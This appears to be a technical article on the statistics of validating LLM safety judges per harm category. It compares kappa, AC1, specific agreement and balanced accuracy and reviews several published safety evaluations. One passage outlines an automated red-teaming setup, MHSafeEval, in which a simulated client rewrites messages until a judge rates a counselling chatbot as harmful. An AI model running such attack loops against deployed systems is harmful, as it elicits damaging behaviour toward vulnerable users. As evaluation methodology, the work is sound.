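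Rarity doesn't explain every low kappa, though. In the table, it lowers kappa through false alarms, but the judge in the running example raises none for self-harm. Its kappa is low because it misses 80% of the cases. Kappa would be 0.20 if half the responses were self-harm, 0.32 at the actual 5%, and 0.33 at 1%. Before attributing a low kappa to prevalence, a developer should calculate the kappa that the judge's sensitivity and specificity would give at 50% prevalence.

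### Is this a defect of kappa?

Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention in 1990 to data with high agreement but low kappa, and many statisticians have since called this a paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters judge whether 125 people have some trait. Both say yes for 118 people. Rater A alone says yes for five and rater B alone for two, and they never both say no. They agree on 94.4% of people, but Scott's pi is −0.03.

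Gwet thinks these raters are clearly reliable and the formula for chance agreement is at fault. The formulas for kappa and pi assume that any rating could be a guess. In Gwet's model, a rater knows the answer for most people and flips a coin for the rest, so two raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Gwet tested this with simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time about a trait that 95% of people had. Kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the model's true reliability, while Gwet's coefficient, AC1, was less than 1% below it.

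The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that Gwet defined the true value within the framework from which he derived AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it. In the example with 125 people, a coefficient near 0 seems fair if the rare answer is the one that matters. Rater A said no for two people and rater B for five others. If "no" meant self-harm, the raters would have flagged seven responses between them without agreeing on any.

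On the other side of the dispute, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* that kappa is a sound measure of reliability rather than agreement. Reliability compares the size of the raters' errors with the variation in the sample. A scale that is off by half a kilogram is reliable enough for adults, whose weights vary by 50 kg or more, but not for newborn babies, whose weights vary by about 3.5 kg, even though its error is the same for both.

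De Vet and colleagues base their main example on a real study in which two rheumatologists looked for joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. The counts in the example are made up to match the study's results. The rheumatologists agree on 38 pairs whether or not they know the order in which the X-rays were taken. Kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and see damage progressing in 80% of pairs, but 0.63 when they don't know it and see progression in 37%.

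De Vet and colleagues conclude that a clinician who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis should not use kappa. But they accept that reliability is the right concept for screening, where a test must pick out the few abnormal cases in a large population. A safety judge often has the same task, searching a stream of mostly harmless responses for the few harmful ones. In that use, the fall in kappa from 0.88 to 0.46 reflects a real problem, because about seven in ten of the judge's flags are wrong at 1% prevalence. The fall is misleading, though, for a developer who wants to know which definitions the judge has misunderstood.

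Researchers who validate LLM judges also disagree about whether to use kappa when classes are imbalanced. Reese and colleagues chose kappa over another measure because they considered it robust to class imbalance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which studies how judges handle ties, omits kappa on the grounds that it is not robust to imbalance, and reports AC1, observed agreement and PABAK, an adjusted kappa, instead. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses AC1 as its main coefficient and gives Fleiss's kappa only for completeness.

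### AC1 and the missed self-harm

AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For a yes/no decision,

AC1 = (po − pe) / (1 − pe), with pe = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average of the two raters' rates for the category. In the running example, the majority label puts 5% of responses in self-harm and the judge puts 1% there, so p is 0.03 and pe is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582. Observed agreement is 0.96, which makes AC1 (0.96 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.96. That is nearly a perfect score for a judge that misses four in five cases. A judge that never used the self-harm label would get 0.95.

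This happens because 2p(1 − p) is close to 0 when a category is rare, so AC1 subtracts almost nothing from observed agreement. AC1 therefore also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, AC1 rises from 0.88 at 50% prevalence to 0.97 at 5% and 0.98 at 1%. Vach and Gerke note that 2p(1 − p) is really the probability that two independent raters with the same rate would *disagree*. It never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also mentions.

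Vach and Gerke also give a case in which two raters each say yes to 90% of items. The raters can disagree on at most 20% of the items, and at that maximum, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

AC1 would also obscure the annotators' disagreement about harassment. The five annotators split three to two on every response that any of them labeled harassment, so their kappa for that category is only 0.47, but their AC1 is 0.93. A developer who switched to AC1 would see high values for both self-harm and harassment and might conclude that nothing needed fixing.

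PABAK has a similar weakness. With two labels, it is observed agreement (po) rescaled as 2 × po − 1. It is 0.92 for self-harm, and would still be 0.90 if the judge never used the label.

Landis and Koch's scale was meant for kappa, so a developer who still reports AC1 shouldn't use it to interpret AC1. Vach and Gerke warn against this, as does the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

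### Specific agreement

De Vet and colleagues recommend a measure that Dice introduced in 1945. Specific agreement is the chance that a second rater gives a category, given that a first rater gave it, and it has separate values for the category and for its absence. For two raters,

agreement on the category = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on its absence = 2d / (2d + b + c)

where a is the number of responses that both raters put in the category, d is the number that neither did, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them did. For the judge and the majority label on self-harm, a is 10, b is 40, c is 0 and d is 950:

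self-harm: 20 / (20 + 40) = 0.33

no self-harm: 1,900 / (1,900 + 40) = 0.98

The first figure shows the problem clearly and is easier to explain than kappa. If either the judge or the panel labels a response self-harm, there is a one-in-three chance that the other does too. The second figure would be high for almost any judge because nearly all responses contain no self-harm. A developer should therefore never publish it alone or average it with the first.

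With more than two raters, the method adds up the tables for all pairs of raters. De Vet, Dikmans and Eekhout described it for yes/no decisions in 2017, and de Vet, Mullender and Eekhout (2018), in *Specific agreement on ordinal and multiple nominal outcomes can be calculated*, extended it to more than two categories. If x of the m raters choose the category for a response, each of them has x − 1 colleagues who agree and m − 1 colleagues in all. Over all responses,

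specific agreement = [sum of x(x − 1)] / [(m − 1) × sum of x]

Three of the five annotators chose harassment on each of the 100 contested responses, so x is 3 for each. The numerator is 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 and the denominator is 4 × 300 = 1,200, which gives a specific agreement of 0.50. This matches the fact that each annotator who chose harassment agreed with two of the other four.

Specific agreement is closely related to Fleiss's category kappa, which equals (specific agreement − p) / (1 − p), where p is the category's share of the votes. For harassment, this kappa is (0.50 − 0.06) / 0.94 = 0.47. The two measures are nearly the same when p is small, so specific agreement can't remove the effect of prevalence. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, specific agreement is 0.94 at 50% prevalence, 0.79 at 5% and 0.46 at 1%. De Vet and colleagues accept this because specific agreement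 can still be read directly as a probability, but it is no better than kappa for ranking harms of different frequency.

Counting every pair also hides the judge again. If the judge joins the annotators as a sixth rater, specific agreement for self-harm is 1,100 / 1,300 = 0.85. The developer should calculate one figure for pairs of annotators and another for the five pairs that consist of the judge and one annotator:

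| Category | Two annotators | Judge and one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1 | 0.33 |
| Harassment | 0.50 | 0.75 |

On harassment the judge agrees with a person more often than another person does, while on self-harm it agrees far less often.

### Adding sensitivity and precision

Like kappa, specific agreement doesn't show which way the judge errs. A judge that found all 50 self-harm responses but also flagged 200 harmless ones would score 0.33 too, although it would need a narrower definition of self-harm instead of a broader one.

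Sensitivity and precision (the share of the judge's flags that are correct) distinguish the two judges. The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 20% and a precision of 100%, while the overcautious judge has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 20%. Developers should report both measures when they are willing to treat the panel's label as correct, which is reasonable for self-harm because the annotators are unanimous. When a bare majority decides the label, as it does for harassment, specific agreement is safer because it doesn't assume that either the judge or the panel is right.

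In machine learning, specific agreement on the category is called the F1 score. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to using F1 to choose a judge, because it changes with prevalence and doesn't count the harmless responses that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. They prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. For self-harm in the running example, it is (0.20 + 1) / 2 = 0.60, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

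| Measure, at 5% prevalence | Judge in the running example | Judge that never flags self-harm | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Specific agreement, self-harm | 0.33 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Specific agreement, no self-harm | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
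| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, so it allows a fair comparison of a judge's performance across categories. Collot and colleagues also argue that it selects the best judge for comparing chatbots. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 83 were safety violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has a higher F1 and a higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but A has a higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

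They argue for A because errors shrink the measured differences between chatbots, and A's errors shrink them less. If one chatbot commits violations ten percentage points more often than another, the expected measured gap is 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B. The true gap is multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. However, A's extra false alarms also add random noise. With that noise taken into account, the two judges separate chatbots about equally well at this prevalence, and B does slightly better at 1%. In the simulation by Collot and colleagues, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75% of the time, and choosing by F1 found it 62% of the time. But the prevalences ranged from 1% to 50%, so few of the simulated violations were as rare as harassment in real traffic.

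The consequences of each type of error also matter. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tests language models that select studies for literature reviews. It uses AC1 to measure agreement but also counts the relevant studies that a model wrongly excluded, since reviewers will usually catch a wrongly included study when they read it in full. If people review everything a safety judge flags, its misses are likewise the more serious error, and the report should include the number of misses.

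### The wrong standard error

Each of these figures is an estimate from a sample, so a developer needs to know how far it might be from the true value. The usual standard error for Fleiss's category kappa is

square root of [2 / (N m (m − 1))]

where N is the number of responses and m the number of raters. Neither kappa nor prevalence appears in it, so it is the same for every category. For the 30 psychiatric patients from 1971 it is √(2 / 900) = 0.047. The output of Gamer's function gives a test statistic of 5.2 for depression and 11.0 for schizophrenia, which are just the two kappas, 0.245 and 0.520, divided by 0.047.

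The formula assumes that the raters label at random, so it is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement at all. Even a poor safety judge can pass that test. If we treat the judge and the majority label as two raters, Fleiss's kappa for self-harm is 0.31, with a standard error of √(2 / 2,000) = 0.032. Kappa is almost ten standard errors above 0, so the judge's agreement with the panel is "highly significant" although it misses 80% of the category.

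Many researchers nevertheless use this standard error for confidence intervals. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, partly blames software such as SPSS and proposes a replacement, which gives each response its own contribution to kappa:

ki = [(ai − pe) − 2(1 − kappa)(ei − pe)] / (1 − pe)

Here ai is the share of rater pairs that agree on response i. For one category, ei is p times the share of raters who chose the category, plus 1 − p times the share who didn't. The average of the ki is kappa, and the standard error is the square root of

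[sum of (ki − kappa)²] / [N (N − 1)]

For the judge and the majority label on self-harm, each of the 10 responses that both flagged contributes 22.5, each of the 40 that the judge missed contributes −5.7, and each of the other 950 contributes 0.33. The standard error is 0.080, two and a half times the usual one, and nearly all of it comes from the 50 self-harm responses. This widens the 95% interval for kappa from 0.25–0.37 to 0.16–0.47.

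Gwet tested both formulas on a simulated population of 3,500 subjects, whom seven raters had sorted into five categories, with an overall kappa of 0.56. He drew 100,000 samples of each size and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value:

| Subjects in the sample | Usual formula | Gwet's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1% | 93.0% |
| 30 | 56.1% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 55.8% | 94.9% |

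Larger samples didn't improve the usual formula's estimates. But that simulation covered the overall kappa for five fairly common categories, and Gwet's approach may do worse when one category is rare. In his 2008 simulation with 95% prevalence, the estimated variance of kappa averaged 0.031 for samples of 20 people, when the true variance was 0.150. With 100 people, the estimate averaged 0.024 and the true variance was 0.025.

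### Resampling the responses

A bootstrap works for any of the coefficients, including the judge-panel kappa, and needs no variance formula. The developer resamples the responses with replacement, as in the AltRA-test, but each response keeps all its labels from the annotators and the judge. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of kappa over a few thousand resamples give a 95% interval. For self-harm, where the judge-panel kappa is 0.32, the interval is roughly 0.17 to 0.47.

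The resampling should match how the developer collected the data. If the developer oversampled suspected self-harm for the validation set, they should resample the suspected and unsuspected responses separately and keep their weights. If the set includes several responses to the same prompt, they should resample prompts and keep each prompt's responses together, because a judge may well make the same mistake on all of them. The interval treats the five annotators as fixed, so it does not cover how much the result would change with five other people.

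The default number of resamples in software needs checking. Reichenheim's kappa command for the statistics program Stata draws only five unless the user sets a higher number, because the default is meant for testing the syntax. *Calculating agreement for dichotomous variables*, an R function for the specific agreement of several raters, will not run with fewer than 200.

Bootstrapping gives unreliable intervals when a category has only a handful of cases. Suppose a random sample of 100 responses includes five of self-harm, and the judge finds one. About 37% of the resamples will leave that response out, and the judge's kappa will be 0 in nearly all of them. If the judge had found none of the five, kappa would be 0 wherever it could be calculated, and the interval would have zero width. The interval for violence in the running example also has zero width, because the judge makes no errors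 and every resample gives a kappa of 1.

For sensitivity, a Wilson interval avoids this. If p is the share of n cases that the judge found, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 150 of 150 | 100% | 98% to 100% |

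With 50 self-harm cases, the developer can be confident that the judge misses most self-harm, but with only five, the judge might find more than half of it. Even if the judge catches all five, it could still miss two in five self-harm cases overall.

### Testing many categories at once

A developer who tests every category will probably get at least one false alarm. Suppose a taxonomy has 14 categories and the judge meets the developer's standard in all of them. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a failure and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%. In practice the tests share annotators and responses, so they aren't independent, and the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 70%.

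The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a category fails only if its p-value is at most 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. Holm's method uses that threshold for the smallest p-value, then 0.05 / 13 for the next, 0.05 / 12 for the one after, and stops at the first category that passes. Like Bonferroni's, it keeps the chance of any false report at or below 5%, and it never detects fewer failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of reported failures that are false. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 14, and reports the k categories with the smallest p-values.

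Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0010, 0.0038, 0.0100 and 0.0300, and the other ten are above 0.05. Without a correction, the judge fails in four categories. It fails in one with Bonferroni's method, two with Holm's and three with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer who is deciding which categories to investigate, because checking some responses unnecessarily does little harm. Holm's method is better for a published claim that a judge fails on a particular harm.

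All these corrections make real failures harder to detect, especially for rare harms. For example, a test might use five cases to check whether the judge finds at least 90% of the cases in a category. At the 5% level, the judge fails if it finds two or fewer. With Bonferroni's correction, it fails only if it finds one or none. A judge that misses half of the cases in the category would fail 50% of the time without the correction and 19% with it.

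Partial pooling assumes that the judge's sensitivities in different categories come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and moves each category's estimate towards the average. Estimates based on few cases move furthest. Suppose the distribution has a mean of 90% and counts for as much as ten extra cases, nine of them found. The estimate for a category is then (cases found + 9) / (cases + 10). If the judge found 4 of 5 cases, its estimated sensitivity rises from 80% to 87%, which keeps the developer from overreacting to one miss.

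Partial pooling can also make a serious failure look mild. If a judge found 1 of 5 cases of a harm, pooling raises its estimated detection rate from 20% to 67%, but if it found 10 of 50, the estimate rises only to 32%. A judge that does well on 13 common harms and badly on a rare one will therefore look better on the rare one than it is. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which categories to check first, but the developer should publish the raw counts beside them and collect more cases of any harm with a low count.

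## What safety evaluations found when they reported each category

Some published evaluations break a judge's results down by harm category or by question, and usually find that the judge does much better on some than on others. But most don't give matching figures for the human annotators, so readers often can't tell whether a low kappa is due to the judge.

### Judges compared with people

Agreement between LLM judges and humans varied most in Reese and colleagues' study of chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The researchers adapted 16 user messages from published case descriptions and collected 64 replies from four chatbots. Two people without clinical training answered seven yes/no questions about each reply and settled their disagreements by discussion. Against these agreed answers, the judges' overall kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.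 On single questions, kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini.

The majority vote of the three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74, slightly below Gemini's alone. Its kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that the first question is the least ambiguous of the seven and that the second is relatively abstract. A judge can check for a referral by reading the reply alone, but it has to compare the reply with the user's message to spot an embellishment. Under the rubric, for example, a reply that sympathises with the feeling of being watched embellishes the delusion if the user never mentioned being watched.

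The two people had an overall kappa of 0.80. Reese and colleagues don't report the kappa between them for each question, although they collected the answers needed to calculate it. A kappa of 0.80 allows for up to about 45 disagreements in 448 answers. If 40 of those were on just two questions, the two people would have disagreed about almost a third of the replies on those questions and hardly any on the others. A judge with a kappa of 0.34 on one of those two questions might then be doing about as well as a person.

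The overall figures may also overstate how well the raters agreed. The researchers probably computed them over all 448 answers at once, which gives raters credit for knowing which questions usually have the answer yes. Suppose two raters guess at random, answering yes to one question for 90% of replies and to another for 10%. They will match on 82% of replies for each question, which is exactly what chance predicts, so both kappas are 0. When the two questions are pooled, yes and no are equally common, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. The overall kappa for separate questions can therefore be higher than the kappa for any one of them, which can't happen with the categories of a single label.

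*IndicSafe* has a much larger human check. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 chatbot replies in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and people labelled 3,000 of them. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the people was 0.64. It varied with the type of prompt that the chatbot was answering:

| Type of prompt | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.71 | 0.696 |
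| Health misinformation | 0.70 | 0.705 |
| Harmless | 0.68 | 0.628 |
| Religious hate or provocation | 0.67 | 0.687 |
| Offensive or hate speech | 0.66 | 0.614 |
| Political manipulation | 0.61 | 0.631 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 | 0.690 |
| Misinformation or conspiracy | 0.59 | 0.712 |
| Tricky or ambiguous | 0.56 | 0.610 |

The researchers sorted the prompts by type in advance, and each kappa measures agreement on the four safety labels for replies to one type of prompt. These kappas therefore differ from the category kappas discussed so far. A low value for hate speech would mean that GPT-4o misjudges replies to hateful prompts, not that it confuses hate with harassment.

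The differences in the middle column could be partly chance. If each type of prompt had about 333 of the 3,000 replies, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.035. Nine samples of that size would typically spread over about 0.10 even if the true kappas were all equal, so the observed spread of 0.15 is weak evidence that the judge handles some types better. (In the psychosis study, seven questions with 64 replies each would spread over about 0.24 by chance. The gap between the majority vote's best and worst questions was 0.63.)

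The ranking also depends on how heavily each kind of error counts. The last column orders the labels as unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe, and counts a confusion between neighbours one ninth as heavily as a confusion between unsafe and safe. With these weights, misinformation rises from second-lowest to highest, while hate speech falls from the middle to second-lowest. The researchers concede that the labels have no strict order, but calling an unsafe reply ambiguous is a smaller mistake than calling it safe. A developer who rewrote the misinformation rubric because of the 0.59 might therefore be revising a category that the judge already handles relatively well.

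Agreement among the annotators was 0.67, again with no breakdown. In a separate analysis of 400 replies, 33 unsafe replies were labelled safe and 15 harmless ones were labelled unsafe. Unlike kappa, these counts show that misses were more common than false alarms, but they combine all types of prompt.

### Three annotators in every category

An older study, *RTP-LX* (2025) by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, includes the human figures that the other two lack. In each of 28 languages, three professional annotators each scored about 1,100 toxic prompts for overall toxicity and for seven kinds of harm, including self-harm and violence. Most of the prompts came from Reddit, and translators adapted them to each culture. For each category, the study reports a weighted kappa between pairs of annotators next to each model's kappa with the majority score.

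The annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.62 and was fairly even across categories. The models agreed with the annotators well on violence, insults and sexual content, but poorly on microaggressions, bias and identity attacks. None could reliably detect microaggressions, such as asking someone where they are "really from". The annotators agreed about as well on these subtler harms as on the others, so human disagreement can't explain why the models did so much worse on them.

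GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the annotators, with an average kappa 0.22 below theirs. The true gap is probably larger, because a majority score is easier to match than one annotator's score.

Llama Guard had the highest percentage agreement of the ten language models but the second-lowest average kappa. The two Llama 3 models recognised toxicity, identity attacks and bias better than the Llama 2 models did, but de Wynter and colleagues write that the Llama 3 models failed at detecting self-harm. Elsewhere they write that all the models did well on self-harm, apparently because the models used each label about as often as people did, which a model can do while labelling the wrong prompts.

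This is the best evidence here that a judge can misapply a category that people understand. But it comes from 2024 models and mostly from text written by internet users, not chatbots. Harmful chatbot replies may be easier or harder to recognise than harmful Reddit comments.

### Judges compared with each other

Two other studies measured only whether judges agree with one another. Nobody labelled the replies for safety by hand, so neither study can show which judge was right. Low agreement is still a warning, because when judges give the same reply different labels, at least one is wrong.

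Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six judges the same chatbot replies to two groups of requests. The first group had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as estimating someone's credit score. The second had 56 requests involving violence, self-harm or other crimes. The judges answered six yes/no questions about each reply. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the six judges for the English replies, with the share of matching labels in brackets:

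| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it include warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

On the safety question, the judges disagree more about advice, since both alpha and the share of matching labels are lower. Much of this disagreement may come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The other judges were far more lenient. If one judge called every reply unsafe and the other five called every reply safe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges (67%) would agree, and alpha would be −0.20. Alpha can therefore fall below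 0 because one judge follows a different policy, even when the judges aren't answering at random.

The gap in alpha on helpfulness is mostly due to how often each label was used. The judges matched on 90% of labels in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. Those figures imply that a single label made up about 93% of the helpfulness labels for advice and about two thirds for violence, so the judges were much more likely to agree by chance about advice. The two groups hardly differed on whether the reply explains itself, and the judges agreed less about violence than about advice on cultural sensitivity.

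The same caution applies to comparing one judge's labels across six languages. For refusals to give advice, Command-A and Gemma each had 99.89% matching labels but an alpha of 0.00. With 300 replies in six languages, a judge gets exactly these values if it marks one reply as a refusal in one language and never uses the label again. One odd label among 1,800 doesn't show that a judge is unreliable, and there were too few refusals to test whether either judge recognises them consistently.

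In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three models built to detect harmful text: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. They collected 6,920 replies by asking five chatbots 346 harmful questions, each under four conditions. In three of the conditions, the chatbot also received documents to draw on.

Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. These three values average 0.54. The study also reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56 for four raters, but the fourth rater is a label for whether the reply contained the harmful information requested. A reply can contain that information and still be rated safe, for instance when it describes a historical event, so 0.56 doesn't purely measure agreement about safety.

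The study has no kappas for its 20 subcategories of harm, but it reports how often each judge flagged replies as unsafe:

| Subcategory | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 8.2% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
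| All 20 subcategories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The three judges' standards look broadly similar in the bottom row but not in the rows above it. ShieldGemma flagged almost no fraud, perhaps because none of its four policies is specifically about fraud, but it flagged chemical weapons twice as often as LlamaGuard did.

A difference between two judges' flag rates also limits how high their kappa can be. Each judge labelled 400 replies about fraud. LlamaGuard flagged about 59 and ShieldGemma flagged one. Even if LlamaGuard flagged that one too, they would disagree on about 58 replies, and kappa would be 0.03. The two judges therefore have almost no agreement beyond chance about fraud, although their overall kappa is nearly 0.5. For cyberattacks, their highest possible kappa is 0.25. Similar flag rates don't show that judges agree. All three flagged abuse at similar rates, but they may have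 flagged different replies.

These differences affect the benchmark's results because Indira Saravanan and Fraser count a reply as unsafe when at least two of the three judges flag it. ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud, so a fraud reply nearly always needed flags from both LlamaGuard and WildGuard to count, while for assault any two of the three judges could provide them. The benchmark therefore applies a stricter test to some crimes than to others, which may explain part of the difference in their harm rates. The researchers note that the three judges' results mostly showed the same trends across chatbots and conditions, so the problem is smaller for those comparisons.

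### Too few human labels in each category

A pilot by Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, illustrates how little a high percentage can mean when the important label is rare. Three models answered 18 test items, and a judge labelled the 54 replies in six ways, including whether they posed a safety risk. Reynolds, who also wrote the items, supplied the human labels. Three of the six comparisons were:

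| Label | Agreement | Agreement if the judge always chose the commonest label | Kappa | Less common labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 |

On safety risk, the judge did worse than a judge that found no risk in any reply would have. Its ratings matched none of Reynolds's labels on the 11 replies that Reynolds had labelled as risky. The judge probably noticed a risk in some of those replies but rated it differently. Kappa was 0.14, and if the label had only two values, no matches on those 11 would have given −0.12. The label must therefore have had several degrees of risk.

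The high kappa for refusals rests on two replies. The pilot is too small to show how well this judge handles any kind of label, and resampling the 18 items gives a 95% interval for safety-risk kappa of −0.09 to 0.33. The labels also come from one person, so the pilot doesn't show how often a second person would have agreed. The judge had the advantages of seeing the expected behaviour for each item and having generated a third of the replies itself.

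Larger benchmarks can have the same problem when they publish results for each category but check only a few replies by hand. *EUDAIMONIA* reports how often 26 models break each of nine requirements. Across all models, the violation rate is 63% for failing to disclose that they are AI, 63% for presenting themselves as a replacement for human relationships, and 54% for flattery. Grok-4.7 has the lowest overall rate, at 13.8%, but its rate for the disclosure requirement is 53.1%.

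These claims depend on the judge being accurate on each requirement. Its overall kappa of 0.71 with human annotators comes from 90 replies, an average of ten for each of the nine requirements, which is too few to estimate kappa reliably for each one. If half of ten replies are violations, changing one verdict moves kappa by about 0.2.

The benchmark does test its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, by replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. This makes the ranking more credible, but not the rates for each requirement. A judge that was too strict about flattery would probably be too strict with every model, so it could get the flattery rate badly wrong and still rank the models correctly.

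*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) depends even more heavily on a judge that is accurate in each category. It simulates counselling sessions and looks for seven kinds of harm, such as gaslighting or making the client dependent. The chatbot can play four roles in each kind of harm, which makes 28 combinations. One model plays the client and rewrites its messages for up to five rounds, stopping when the judge, GPT-4o mini, rates the session's harm at 2 or more out of 5. The overall success rate ranges from 91.4% to 99.7% across eight chatbots, and for most of them it reaches or approaches 100% on dependency, gaslighting and treating ordinary emotions as disorders.

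Repeated attempts increase the chance of at least one false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of harmless sessions in some category, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one of five harmless sessions 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A success rate near 100% could therefore mean that chatbots are very vulnerable in that category, or it could partly reflect the judge's false alarms. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between their judge and human annotators, but having humans check even ten sessions for each combination would require 280 sessions.

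### Do judges mainly miss subtle harms?

Several of these results suggest that judges recognise blatant harm well and subtle harm badly. De Wynter and colleagues found this with human labels. In the psychosis study, the judges did best on missing referrals, which are easy to see, and the majority vote did worst on embellishment. The six judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared also agreed much more on the safety of replies to violent requests than on that of financial or legal advice.

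Other results don't fit the pattern of judges missing subtle harms more often. Fraud and cyberattacks are not particularly subtle, yet ShieldGemma flagged them far less often than the other two judges did. The Llama 3 models had trouble with self-harm, and the order of the categories in *IndicSafe* changes with the weighting. It is also easy to call a harm subtle after seeing that a judge missed it. The pattern may help a developer choose which categories to check first, but it doesn't justify skipping categories whose harms look obvious.

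The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a judge's overall agreement is a poor guide to its agreement on any one category. The psychosis study and *RAG-Safety-Bench* both found differences between categories that are too large to be due to chance, and in *RTP-LX* the models' agreement with people varied much more than the annotators' agreement with each other.

None of the studies reports a judge like the one in the running example, which has an overall kappa of 0.93 but often misses a harm that every annotator recognises. The judges' overall kappas with people were mostly between about 0.4 and 0.75, low enough to suggest many errors even without results for each category. It is also unclear how much agreement varies between categories for the strongest current models. The newest safety judge here with a human check is Claude Opus 4.6 in *EUDAIMONIA*, and ten replies per requirement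 are too few to measure that variation.

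## Tracing a low figure to the judge, the rubric or the annotators

A low judge-panel kappa shows that the judge and the annotators disagree about a category, but not who is wrong. The judge may misread the rubric, the annotators may misread it, or the rubric may not settle the question. A developer who kept every vote can narrow down the cause by comparing how well the judge agrees with the annotators to how well they agree with each other, checking which labels each side gave and which way the judge errs, and reading the cases.

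### Two kappas side by side

The human-only category kappa shows whether the annotators share a reading of the category, and the judge-panel kappa shows whether the judge follows it.

| Among annotators | Judge and panel | Likeliest explanation | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The judge follows a shared reading | Violence (1 and 1), hate (1 and 1) |
| High | Low | The judge departs from a shared reading | Self-harm (1 and 0.32) |
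| Low | High | The category divides people, and the judge sides with the majority | Harassment (0.47 and 1) |
| Low | Low | The definition is unclear, and the judge may have faults of its own | None |

No fixed threshold separates a high kappa from a low one. When a category is rare, false alarms lower both kappas, so the gap between them is usually more informative than either value alone.

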